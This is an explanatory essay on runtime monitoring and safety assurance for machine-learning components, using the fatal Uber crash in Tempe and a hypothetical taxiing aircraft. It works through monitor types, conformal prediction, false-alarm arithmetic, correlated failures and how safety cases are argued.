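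Designers can sometimes avoid the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. An airport could keep carts off certain taxiways, though it would have to enforce the rule.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a dry road with street lighting.

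The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the NTSB's record of what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
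| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

The tracking software never determined the pedestrian's path because the classification of her kept changing. According to KPBS (2019), the system did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian, and its designers had not built the braking system to avoid an imminent collision.

Uber's engineers had also added a feature called action suppression, because false alarms could cause needless violent manoeuvres. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the feature delayed any planned braking for one second while alerting the safety driver. The driver was watching a video and braked only after the impact.

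Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds earlier. This is the company's own claim about a scene it had already studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining the sensors particularly poor, but add that nobody knows how to assure the better methods now in use.

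Two simple checks might have helped. Software could have detected that the classification changed at least six times in 4.4 seconds, even without knowing the right answer. A separate safety system could also have ignored the classification and kept a safe distance from anything solid, since a car should not hit a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this design, among others.

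### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort perception monitors by what they are meant to detect:

- An *operating-domain monitor* checks whether the system is within its approved conditions.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An *output monitor* looks for signs of an error in what the network produces, including the values in its internal layers. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring.

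They built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

Their operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within set ranges. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It must also stay within limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Satellite and inertial sensors could supply these values in flight, and engineers can verify the range checks by conventional methods. The approved domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the data set has no weather records.

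The out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of sharp edges. To set the accepted range for each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to its values in the training images and excluded the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its range.

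Each time the network detects a runway, its last layer produces a list of numbers, which the output monitor checks against a set of boxes. To build the boxes, the researchers collected the lists for the correct detections in the training images and divided them into groups. For each group, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value at each position in the list, and these ranges define a box. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, and in one group the first ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from −1 to 3. A new detection with the values 4 and 2 is inside the box. One with the values 4 and 6 is outside, and the monitor rejects it unless another box contains it.

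Leaving wrong detections out of the boxes matters because they tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can stretch a box a long way. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* on networks that classify small images. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were genuine stayed at about 68%.

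Output monitors can also use the network's own confidence score, compare the outputs of several networks, or check whether successive outputs are consistent. A consistency check might raise an alarm when an object vanishes between frames or when its label changes, as it did in Tempe.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used a public set of synthetic landing images. They removed the 36% of training images that were outside the operating domain, trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and tuned it on 1,458 images of 5 other runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways. They counted the network's output for an image as wrong if it missed the runway or marked something else as one. A detection counted only if the overlap between the network's rectangle and the true one was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

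The network was wrong on about 20% of the test images. The results in the table are shares of all test images, except for the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected (safety gain) | Wrong but accepted (residual hazard) | Correct but rejected (availability cost) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
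| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. On this test set, the operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors did little better. The operating-domain monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19.1% and caught 20%. The output monitor did about twice as well as chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images.

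Dario and colleagues cite the monitors' combined gain, which nearly equals the sum of their separate gains, as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weak because the gains from random alarms would add up in much the same way. In fairness to the operating-domain monitor, it is meant to enforce the approved conditions, so it should reject an image from outside them even when the network happens to be right.

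A second experiment added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. These are some of the results, converted into shares of the wrong and of the correct images:

| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | Errors caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Correct images it rejected | Errors caught by output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, weakest | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% | 12% |
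| Random noise, strongest | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Brightness, strongest | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Fog, weakest | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

Under noise and strong brightness, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected so many images that it effectively switched the network off. That is reasonable if the camera has failed, and Dario and colleagues accept it because such images are rare. But under frosted blur, the monitor rejected about as many images as it had without any corruption. The output monitor did worst under the strongest noise, when it was most needed. It relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

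Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors and a small network to illustrate their framework, so better designs may well achieve higher availability.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution monitoring is based on the assumption that a network works well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues tested how far this holds by assuming a perfect detector that identifies every unusual image and never rejects an ordinary one. They paired each of three ordinary image collections with nine unusual sets, which contained new kinds of object, images with altered brightness or blur, or adversarial examples. Using two network designs gave 54 cases.

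The perfect detector still missed errors because the networks also misclassified some ordinary images. Even with new kinds of object, which the networks can never classify correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. With the altered images and adversarial examples, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

In normal service, even a perfect detector of unusual inputs could miss far more than 7% of the network's errors, because unusual inputs are much rarer than in these tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and on every unusual one. A perfect detector would catch 99% of the errors if half the images were unusual, but only about 9% if one in a thousand were, because most of the errors would then occur on ordinary images.

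It is also unclear when an input counts as "unusual". Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. A monitor that rejects every image from the first step onwards discards many correct answers, while one that rejects only those from the last step accepts many wrong ones. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging every monitor by the network errors it catches, whatever it was designed to detect.

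A monitor's developers usually have no examples of the inputs it will have to reject, so they can only describe ordinary inputs and have the monitor reject whatever doesn't fit. This fails when an unusual situation produces an ordinary-looking image. For example, a blacked-out centreline that shines in the rain may look just like a real line at another airport. A monitor that examines only the image can't tell the two apart, however much data its developers collect. It needs other information, such as a map.

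### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives an estimate a margin of error instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Dario and colleagues class it as an uncertainty estimation method and cite applications to railway signals and runway detection.

For the taxiing network, engineers would first collect n labelled frames that played no part in training, each from a different journey. For every frame they calculate a score, here the size of the network's error:

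sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

They then sort the scores and choose α, the share of margins that may turn out too small. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 frames and an α of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.2 metres, every estimate in service gets a margin of 1.2 metres either way. The guarantee is that, for a new frame,

P(true distance is within q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α

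If the new frame comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 errors are ranked. The error is within the margin if it is among the 990 smallest, which has a 99% chance. This proof does not depend on how the network works, although a bad network gets a wide margin.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*: the new frame and the calibration frames could swap places without changing any probabilities. Drawing all the frames at random from the same conditions ensures this. As with a generalisation bound, a guarantee calibrated on dry days does not cover a wet evening.

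Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average, so the margin could be too small on every frame in a rare condition. Engineers can calibrate each condition separately, but they need enough journeys in each. The number of journeys also limits how small α can be, because k can't exceed n, so an α of one in a million needs at least 999,999 journeys.

A constant margin can't serve as a monitor because it doesn't distinguish difficult frames from easy ones. Engineers can instead divide each error by u(x), a separate estimate of the frame's difficulty, and calibrate q on these scaled errors. The margin for a new frame is then q × u(x). If q is 2.5, a clear frame with a u(x) of 0.4 metres gets a margin of 1 metre, and a frame full of glare with a u(x) of 1.5 metres gets a margin of 3.75 metres. The monitor could reject any frame whose margin exceeds the 3 metres the aircraft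 can tolerate.

The guarantee remains valid even if u predicts difficulty poorly, but the monitor will then reject the wrong frames. The 99% also applies to all frames together, not to the accepted frames alone. If the monitor rejects half the frames, every failure could be in the accepted half, where the failure rate would be 2%.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a better taxiing network is wrong on only 1 frame in 10,000. Its monitor catches 95% of the wrong frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct ones. In a million frames there are:

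- 100 wrong frames, of which the monitor catches 95
- 999,900 correct frames, of which it rejects 9,999.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are genuine. At ten frames a second, there is a false alarm about every ten seconds.

In general, if p is the share of frames that are wrong, c the share of these that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

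As a network improves, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are genuine, unless the false-alarm rate also falls. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a network that is wrong on 1 frame in 1,000, about 9% of the alarms would be genuine. If the network were wrong on 1 frame in 10,000, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

For the same reason, the share of alarms that are genuine in a test does not apply in service. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor that uses simple rules on brightness and blur to protect a network that inspects welds for the carmaker Renault. The laboratory LNE tested the monitor independently on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were genuine.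 The share of genuine alarms would be lower in a factory where bad images are rarer than in the test. LNE counted an alarm as genuine if the image was degraded, whether or not the network had judged the weld correctly.

### Checking over several frames

Kaakai and Raffi argue that one wrong prediction should not endanger a well-designed system, so a monitor should look for errors that persist. They propose checking the recent past and the near future as well as the present, but they report results only for checks on the current image.

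The taxiing monitor could wait for three alarms in a row before it brakes. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which means a needless stop about every 28 hours instead of every ten seconds. The monitor would miss few additional dangerous errors, because each lasts at least ten frames. If it has an independent 95% chance of detecting the error in each frame, the chance of three alarms in a row within those ten frames is over 99.9%.

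Waiting for the third alarm takes 0.2 seconds longer than acting on the first, so the aircraft rolls another 2 metres and needs 32 metres of pavement instead of 30. Waiting for ten alarms would add 9 metres instead of 2.

However, it is unrealistic to assume that frames are independent, because a harmless shadow that triggers a false alarm will usually still be there in the next frame. Suppose 1% of correct frames still trigger an alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False alarms then come in about 36 episodes an hour, and 81% of these last at least three frames, so the aircraft would stop about every two minutes. Similarly, a monitor that misses glare in one frame will probably miss it in the next nine.

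Uber's action suppression crudely treated a sudden need to brake as a probable false alarm and waited one second for the situation to become clear. A car at 40 miles per hour covers 18 metres in that time, and in Tempe the last reclassification came only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Designers have to count any waiting time as part of the time needed to stop. If there isn't enough time to wait, they need a monitor with fewer false alarms per frame.

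### A monitor for centreline tracking

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu describe a monitor they built for a real centreline-tracking network. The network estimates the distance from the line and the heading error. They tested it in a flight simulator, where a statistical program chose the starting position, heading and time of day for each run, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

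Success meant that the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than those in the training set, and by mid-afternoon the aircraft's shadow appeared in the images. Engineers can turn such a result directly into an operating-domain rule.

The monitor checks formulas that include time. One allows a heading outside its normal range if this lasts less than 2 seconds, and another can limit such lapses to three in 20 seconds. With a third, the monitor raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for over 10 seconds. At the system's maximum speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 metres sideways in 10 seconds. It would still be on a wide runway, but would have left the hypothetical taxiway, which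 has 5 metres on each side.

The heading rules use the network's own estimates, so they can miss a steady error in those estimates. He et al. acknowledge that a more realistic study would add satellite positions and runway maps.

Their most original check is for dirt or an insect on the lens. The network tolerates dark spots in most parts of the image, so rejecting every image with one would cause many false alarms. The researchers therefore simulated spots all over the image and mapped the areas where they caused failures, which were near the horizon and close to the front wheel. During operation, conventional code finds the blocked parts of the image, compares them with the map and calculates a risk. The monitor then checks whether the risk persists.

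*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a follow-up by He and Schumann, adds a second network that is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to this network when a spot appears in an area that is critical for the first, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable. An example rule prevents rapid switching by requiring that image quality has been poor for 10 seconds and that the second network has been inactive for 20 seconds.

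Both papers show that engineers can turn knowledge of a network's weaknesses into precise rules. Neither reports how many errors the monitor catches or how often it raises a false alarm, so they don't support a claim about failure rates.

### Who assures a learned monitor?

A monitor that learns from data seems to give its developers a second component that they can't assure. He and Schumann describe their monitor as traditional software that engineers certify separately, which partly answers this objection. The code that compares dark spots with a map is short and precisely specified. But the map comes from simulated runs, so if the simulator shows dirt unrealistically, the map will be wrong even if the code is correct.

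The box monitor has the same weakness. Its check, whether a number lies between two limits, is trivial to verify, but the limits come from the network's internal values. If the taxiing network responds to glare exactly as it does to paint, its internal values will fall inside a box for paint and the monitor will accept them. One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a monitor should not share a dangerous failure mode with the model it checks. A monitor that reads the model's internal values probably cannot fully satisfy this principle.

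Bloomfield and Rushby propose using a learned monitor where a miss is tolerable. They describe a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An assured emergency system, which detects only that something is in the way, would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system between the two, with its own learned perception, could change lanes early. If it fails to, the car makes an unpleasant stop, but the safety argument still rests on the emergency system. The learned layer only has to make such stops acceptably rare, which takes much less evidence than if the safety argument rested on it.

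They also suggest several simple emergency systems, each suited to particular conditions. For example, radar with automatic braking might suit dense traffic, while a camera with conventional software, which looks further ahead, might suit a fast road. An assured detector would have to select the right system, but recognising the type of road is probably easier than recognising everything on it.

This works only for hazards that conventional equipment can detect. A laser scanner can detect a baggage cart, but it may miss a tow bar lying flat on the taxiway. If only a learned monitor can detect the tow bar, a miss by the monitor leads to a collision, so the monitor needs as much assurance as a network that steers.

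## Working out how far a monitor lowers the failure rate, and making the safety case

How good a monitor has to be depends on how often the ML component goes wrong and how rare the resulting accidents must be. Let p be the rate of the component's dangerous errors, c the monitor coverage, and f the chance that the fallback fails once the monitor has called on it. An error can get past the monitor, which happens with probability 1 − c, or the monitor can catch it and the fallback can fail, which happens with probability c·f. Therefore

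remaining rate = p[(1 − c) + c·f]

The regulator allows the taxiing aircraft to leave the pavement at most once per million hours, whatever the cause. Burst tyres and failed steering will cause some of these departures, so suppose the engineers allot a tenth of the limit, 10⁻⁷ per hour, to wrong distance estimates. Suppose also that they have improved the network until it makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, so p is 10⁻⁴. The monitor and the brakes together may then fail on at most one in a thousand of these errors.

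| Coverage, c | Chance that the fallback fails, f | Remaining rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.999 | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁷ |

The coverage in the first row, which the three combined monitors achieved on ordinary images in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, would roughly halve the accident rate. A coverage c of 0.999 is enough only if the brakes never fail, so in practice c must be higher. If the brakes fail more than once in a thousand calls, no monitor can reach the target.

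The formula also leaves out accidents that the monitor causes. In the earlier example, a monitor with one false alarm per million checks stopped the aircraft needlessly every 28 hours. If one in 100,000 of those stops made the aircraft skid off the pavement, they alone would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ departures per hour, more than three times the allowance.

### Testing the monitor

By the 3/r rule, engineers need to see the monitor catch about 3,000 independent errors without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. The network produces one error every 10,000 hours, so waiting for that many to occur naturally would take 3 × 10⁷ hours of taxiing. In the same time, engineers could test the whole aircraft against the 10⁻⁷ target without analysing the monitor.

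The two figures are the same for any network. If the network makes p errors per hour and the target is T failures per hour, the monitor may miss a share T/p of the errors, and demonstrating this takes 3p/T errors. Collecting that many takes 3/T hours, whatever the value of p. With a network ten times better, 300 errors would be enough, but each would take ten times as long to appear. A hundred aircraft taxiing eight hours a day would need about a century in either case.

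A monitor therefore reduces the evidence needed only if engineers can establish its coverage without waiting for errors to occur naturally. They can assure coverage by design, as Simplex does, or they can cause errors on purpose.

Deliberately causing errors works well for testing the satellite-based monitor. On a closed taxiway, engineers replace the network's estimate with one that is 6 metres out and see whether the aircraft stops before the grass. At two minutes per trial, 3,000 trials take 100 hours. Each trial tests the monitor, the switch and the brakes together, so the result covers both missed errors and brake failures. The monitor responds only to the aircraft's position and heading, so it doesn't matter whether the error was caused by engineers or by glare. The engineers have to vary whatever affects the monitor or the brakes, such as speed, grip and satellite reception.

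The same trials could not test a monitor that examines the camera image, because the image stays normal when engineers change the estimate. Engineers would have to alter images until the network fails, and the coverage they measure would then depend on the alterations they choose. In the runway experiment, the output monitor's coverage varied widely with the type of corruption. Nobody knows which mixture of alterations matches the errors that will occur in service, and engineers can find out only by waiting for those errors to occur.

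Engineers also need evidence for p. Showing that dangerous errors occur less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 error-free hours, which a hundred aircraft could complete in under six weeks. If engineers have 95% confidence in the figure for p and 95% in the figure for the combined performance of the monitor and brakes, their confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

### Why failures coincide

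Multiplying the failure rates of the network and the monitor would avoid the 3,000 trials, but it assumes that the two fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it simplistic to conclude that, if each fails once in 10,000 demands, both fail together once in 100 million.

Suppose the monitor is a second network with its own camera. On 99 journeys in 100, neither network fails. The other journey takes place on wet pavement under a low sun, where each network has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Each therefore fails on 1 journey in 1,000, and multiplication predicts that they fail together on one in a million. The true figure is

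0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. This happens even though the networks do not influence each other and fail independently on any given wet evening. The monitor is right on 99.9% of journeys, but it catches only 90% of the first network's errors, and c in the formula is the 90%.

In general, let a and b be the chances that the component and the monitor fail in given conditions. Averaged over all conditions,

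chance that both fail = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same conditions are hard for both. It is about zero for a camera and a satellite receiver, because glare has little to do with whether a building blocks the satellite signal. Multiplying their failure probabilities is therefore roughly right. The covariance can be negative if each does best where the other does worst.

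Experiments confirm that separate development doesn't eliminate the covariance. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million test cases on 27 programs written separately from one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The fallback can also fail at the same time as the network. Glare of this kind needs wet pavement, which also gives the aircraft its longest stopping distance. The value of f has to come from trials in the wet, when the brakes will be needed, because an average over the year would be too low.

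Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, and that combined perception systems outperform their individual members, but they object to quantifying the benefit in a particular case. Confirming a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ by test would take 3 × 10⁸ demands, which is the original problem again. Engineers can, however, justify modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent. Collecting more hard cases doesn't solve the problem either, since new ones seem to keep turning up. They ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels by another car, as happened with the Cruise robotaxi.

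### A monitor that may have no faults

Multiplication is legitimate in one important case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a complex channel paired with one so simple that engineers can seriously claim it contains no faults. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel has any fault at all. Then

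chance that the system fails on that demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one (the monitor) has a fault. A hard input cannot change whether the monitor has a fault, because that was settled when its engineers finished it. The two events are therefore independent once p_A and p_B are known. The result is a bound because it assumes that a faulty monitor misses every error the complex channel makes.

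The second factor is the probability that the monitor contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails. For the taxiing aircraft, with p at 10⁻⁴ per hour and 99.9% confidence that the monitor is fault-free, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 95% confidence, it rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

"Fault-free" has to cover the braking rule and the map as well as the code, because correct code will still miss errors if the map puts the taxiway edge in the wrong place. Hardware failures, such as a broken receiver or a worn brake, need their own failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby also consider a monitor that intervenes when it shouldn't. A low p_A doesn't make these needless stops less likely, because they can happen even when the network is right.

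The hardest condition to meet is that the assessor's doubts about p_A and p_B be independent. Nobody knows either value exactly, and one oversight can make both worse. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hazard analysis omitted slush, which would give the monitor a faulty braking rule and also make the network err once per 100 hours. That possibility alone contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for linked doubts with a conservative bound that needs only three estimates.

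The bound is also an average over the assessor's uncertainty. If the monitor has a fault, every aircraft in the fleet has the same one, and the true rate could be as high as 10⁻⁴. A regulator has to decide whether a 0.1% chance of that is acceptable.

Confidence of 99.9% is hard to reach through reviews and proofs alone, but testing the monitor on induced errors can make up the difference. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure before testing that the monitor has no faults. By conservative Bayesian inference, once the monitor has caught about 20 errors in a row, the chance that it misses the next is below one in a thousand, even in the worst case. An assessor who began by considering every miss rate equally plausible would need about 1,000 catches in a row. The induced errors must still be representative of those the network will make, and 20 trials can't cover many variations in conditions such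 as rain and low light. Even so, this reasoning supports using a simple monitor, because engineers can understand it well enough to have justified confidence in it before they test it.

### The argument against relying on prevention

Bloomfield and Rushby's main conclusion from the same arithmetic is that fault prevention cannot be the main strategy. Testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is low enough for a critical system, so most of the confidence has to come from understanding why the system works. They don't think anyone understands a trained model that well. Developers hope that a network that works on its training examples will work on similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this, so there is little justified prior confidence for a feasible amount of testing to build on.

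For conventional software, engineers put fault prevention first and use fault tolerance mainly to handle broken hardware. This approach puts tolerance first for ML, partly because monitoring a property is easier than proving it. A proof must show that the property holds in every circumstance, while a monitor only has to check the one that the aircraft is in. Engineers already treat bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

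The argument is based on current knowledge, so it could weaken if researchers learn to explain networks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it well short of what assurance needs. The strength of the argument also depends on the level of assurance required. They associate weak assurance with failure rates of about 10⁻³, modest with 10⁻⁶ and strong with 10⁻⁹, and accept that statistically valid testing may be enough when only modest confidence is needed.

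### What each architecture allows engineers to claim

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs in which ML perception builds a picture of the surroundings and an ML action system decides what to do. A guard is a monitor that can also override the action system.

| | Design | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ML perception and actions with no guard | No assured claim |
| 2 | A conventional backup guard with its own simple perception | Assured, for hazards the guard can detect and handle |
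| 3 | A conventional guard that checks actions against the ML picture | Not assured, because the picture may be wrong |
| 4 | The action guard of design 3 and a conventional backup | Assured by the backup, which should have to intervene less often |
| 5 | An action guard with a second ML picture of its own | Not assured, because neither picture is |
| 6 | Two different ML perception systems that contribute to one picture, with an action guard | Weakly assured |
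| 7 | Design 6 with a conventional backup | Assured by the backup, with some assurance that interventions will be rare |
| 8 | Design 7 with several backups, and an assured detector that selects one to suit the conditions | Assured, with fewer false alarms and less abrupt interventions |

Every design with an assured claim contains conventional equipment that can keep the system safe on its own. The extra ML in the later designs makes the system more pleasant to use and reduces how often it needs the backup, but the safety claim doesn't depend on that ML. The taxiing aircraft with its satellite monitor is an example of design 2. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances between cars, fits design 3 if the rules use the same perception as the driving system. In that case, the rules don't protect a pedestrian whom the perception misses.

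Nuclear power plants have long worked this way. A control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds while it continues to operate. If the limitation system fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to support the strong safety claim. The limitation system is there mainly because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

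Unlike a reactor, though, a road has no short list of quantities to watch. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that emergency braking deals with forward collisions, whereas a US study of 5.9 million crashes sorted them into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association found existing automatic brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. For a car, then, the assurance in design 2 may cover only a small part of the danger. The layers also have to be designed together, because a manoeuvre that the main system correctly classifies as safe may still trigger the backup, so the main system has to avoid it.

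### The reply from those who would assure the model

Supporters of assuring the model can argue from the coverage formula. If nobody can build an assurable monitor for a hazard, engineers can claim no coverage in the safety case, and the remaining failure rate is p. The only way to reduce the risk is then to improve the component.

They can also offer evidence, because the component's error rate is sometimes easier to measure than the accident rate. One example is the tow bar lying flat on the taxiway, which the laser scanner may miss. Suppose inspection records show that a tow bar lies in an aircraft's path once per 10,000 hours of taxiing. If the network misses fewer than one in a thousand, the collision rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers can demonstrate that miss rate by laying out tow bars 3,000 times in different places, weather and light. This works without a monitor because the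 rarity of the hazard provides the factor of 10,000 that a monitor would otherwise have to help provide.

I think this is the best case for assuring the model, and it works as long as the staged tow bars resemble the real ones and the inspection records are reliable. It doesn't work when the hazard is common. A car in a city meets pedestrians all the time, so the hazard's rarity no longer provides a factor of 10,000, and the perception system has to meet almost the whole target itself.

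For a common hazard with no assurable monitor, Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between guards that are assurable but crude and guards that behave acceptably but need ML for perception. They consider trustworthy perception good practice but not yet an adequate basis for assurance. Neither side can currently justify a rate of 10⁻⁷ for such a hazard. The developer can remove the hazard, for example by keeping pedestrians off the route, or reduce the harm by driving slowly. Otherwise the regulator has to accept a weaker claim based on testing and limit how many vehicles depend on it.

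Even where a guard exists, fault prevention and runtime monitoring each depend on evidence from the other. The taxiing calculation needs a value for p, which only work on the network can provide. The claim that the backup in Designs 7 and 8 will rarely intervene also relies partly on ML perception.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as a hierarchy of claims, in which each argument step supports a claim with narrower claims or evidence. For a guarded system, they want the safety case to have separate parts for the monitor and its response, and an argument connecting them to the part about the main system.

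The top claim for the taxiing aircraft might be: "Within its operating domain, the aircraft leaves the pavement because of a wrong distance estimate, or the monitor's response to one, at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour." A fragment of the case below it could look like this:

| | Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The network makes at most one dangerous error per 10,000 hours | Checks on the training data; 30,000 hours of taxiing without a dangerous error | Did those hours include enough wet evenings, and did anyone retrain the network during them? |
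| B | The monitor and brakes fail on fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 | Proof of the braking rule; verified code; 3,000 induced errors, all handled safely | Were the induced errors all sudden jumps, or did some build up slowly? |
| C | Conditions that mislead the network don't make the monitor or brakes more likely to fail | Separate sensors, processors and power supplies; braking trials in the wet | Do the network and the monitor share any information? |
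| D | Needless stops hardly ever take the aircraft off the pavement | Count of false alarms; skid tests | How much of the allowance is left for this? |

Claim A depends on fault prevention and measurement, and AMLAS provides templates for that part of the argument. Claim B depends on the monitor. Claim C allows the engineers to multiply the figures from A and B, and is the claim developers are most likely to leave unstated.

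This safety case has serious flaws even if every test result is correct. The figures in claims A and B multiply to exactly 10⁻⁷, which is the whole allowance, so there is no room for the needless stops in claim D. The case also omits accidents caused by those stops, because the top claim covers the monitor's response only to wrong estimates, and a false alarm occurs when the estimate is right. The developer should widen the top claim to include these accidents and tighten claim B, for example to one failure in 2,000, which would take 6,000 induced errors to demonstrate.

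Claim C has a less obvious weakness. The team calculated its training labels with a satellite receiver mounted 2 metres to the right of the camera. If nobody corrected for this, the network learned the 2-metre error. If the monitor uses the same receiver, also uncorrected, it makes the same error, and the two outputs will agree while the aircraft follows a path 2 metres from the line. Separate processors and power supplies don't prevent this, because both systems rely on the same measurement of the receiver's position, made in a hangar. A reviewer would find the shared error only by tracing where each number came from.

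Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be *indefeasible*, meaning roughly that no further credible doubt would overturn its conclusion, and they want people to challenge it deliberately. The reviewer's task is to look for ways all the evidence could be true and the claim still false. Neat presentation can hinder this search, because a complete table makes the case look finished. An assessor who works for neither the developer nor the airline is more likely to keep looking.

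### Why general-purpose models are harder

All of this begins with a hazard analysis, for which engineers need to know what the system is for. The taxiing network estimates one distance, and engineers can list what happens if that distance is wrong, late or missing. A large language model will attempt almost any task put into words. Bloomfield and Rushby note that its hazards include those of every function it might perform, in every setting where someone might use it. They add that such a model should perhaps have stronger assurance than any single application, because it will face more demands than any of them.

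A general guard around the model has the same difficulty. If a user asks the model to rewrite a passage, the guard may be unable to determine whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into such guards cannot provide automated protection or assurance, although they might help people who add controls for a specific application.

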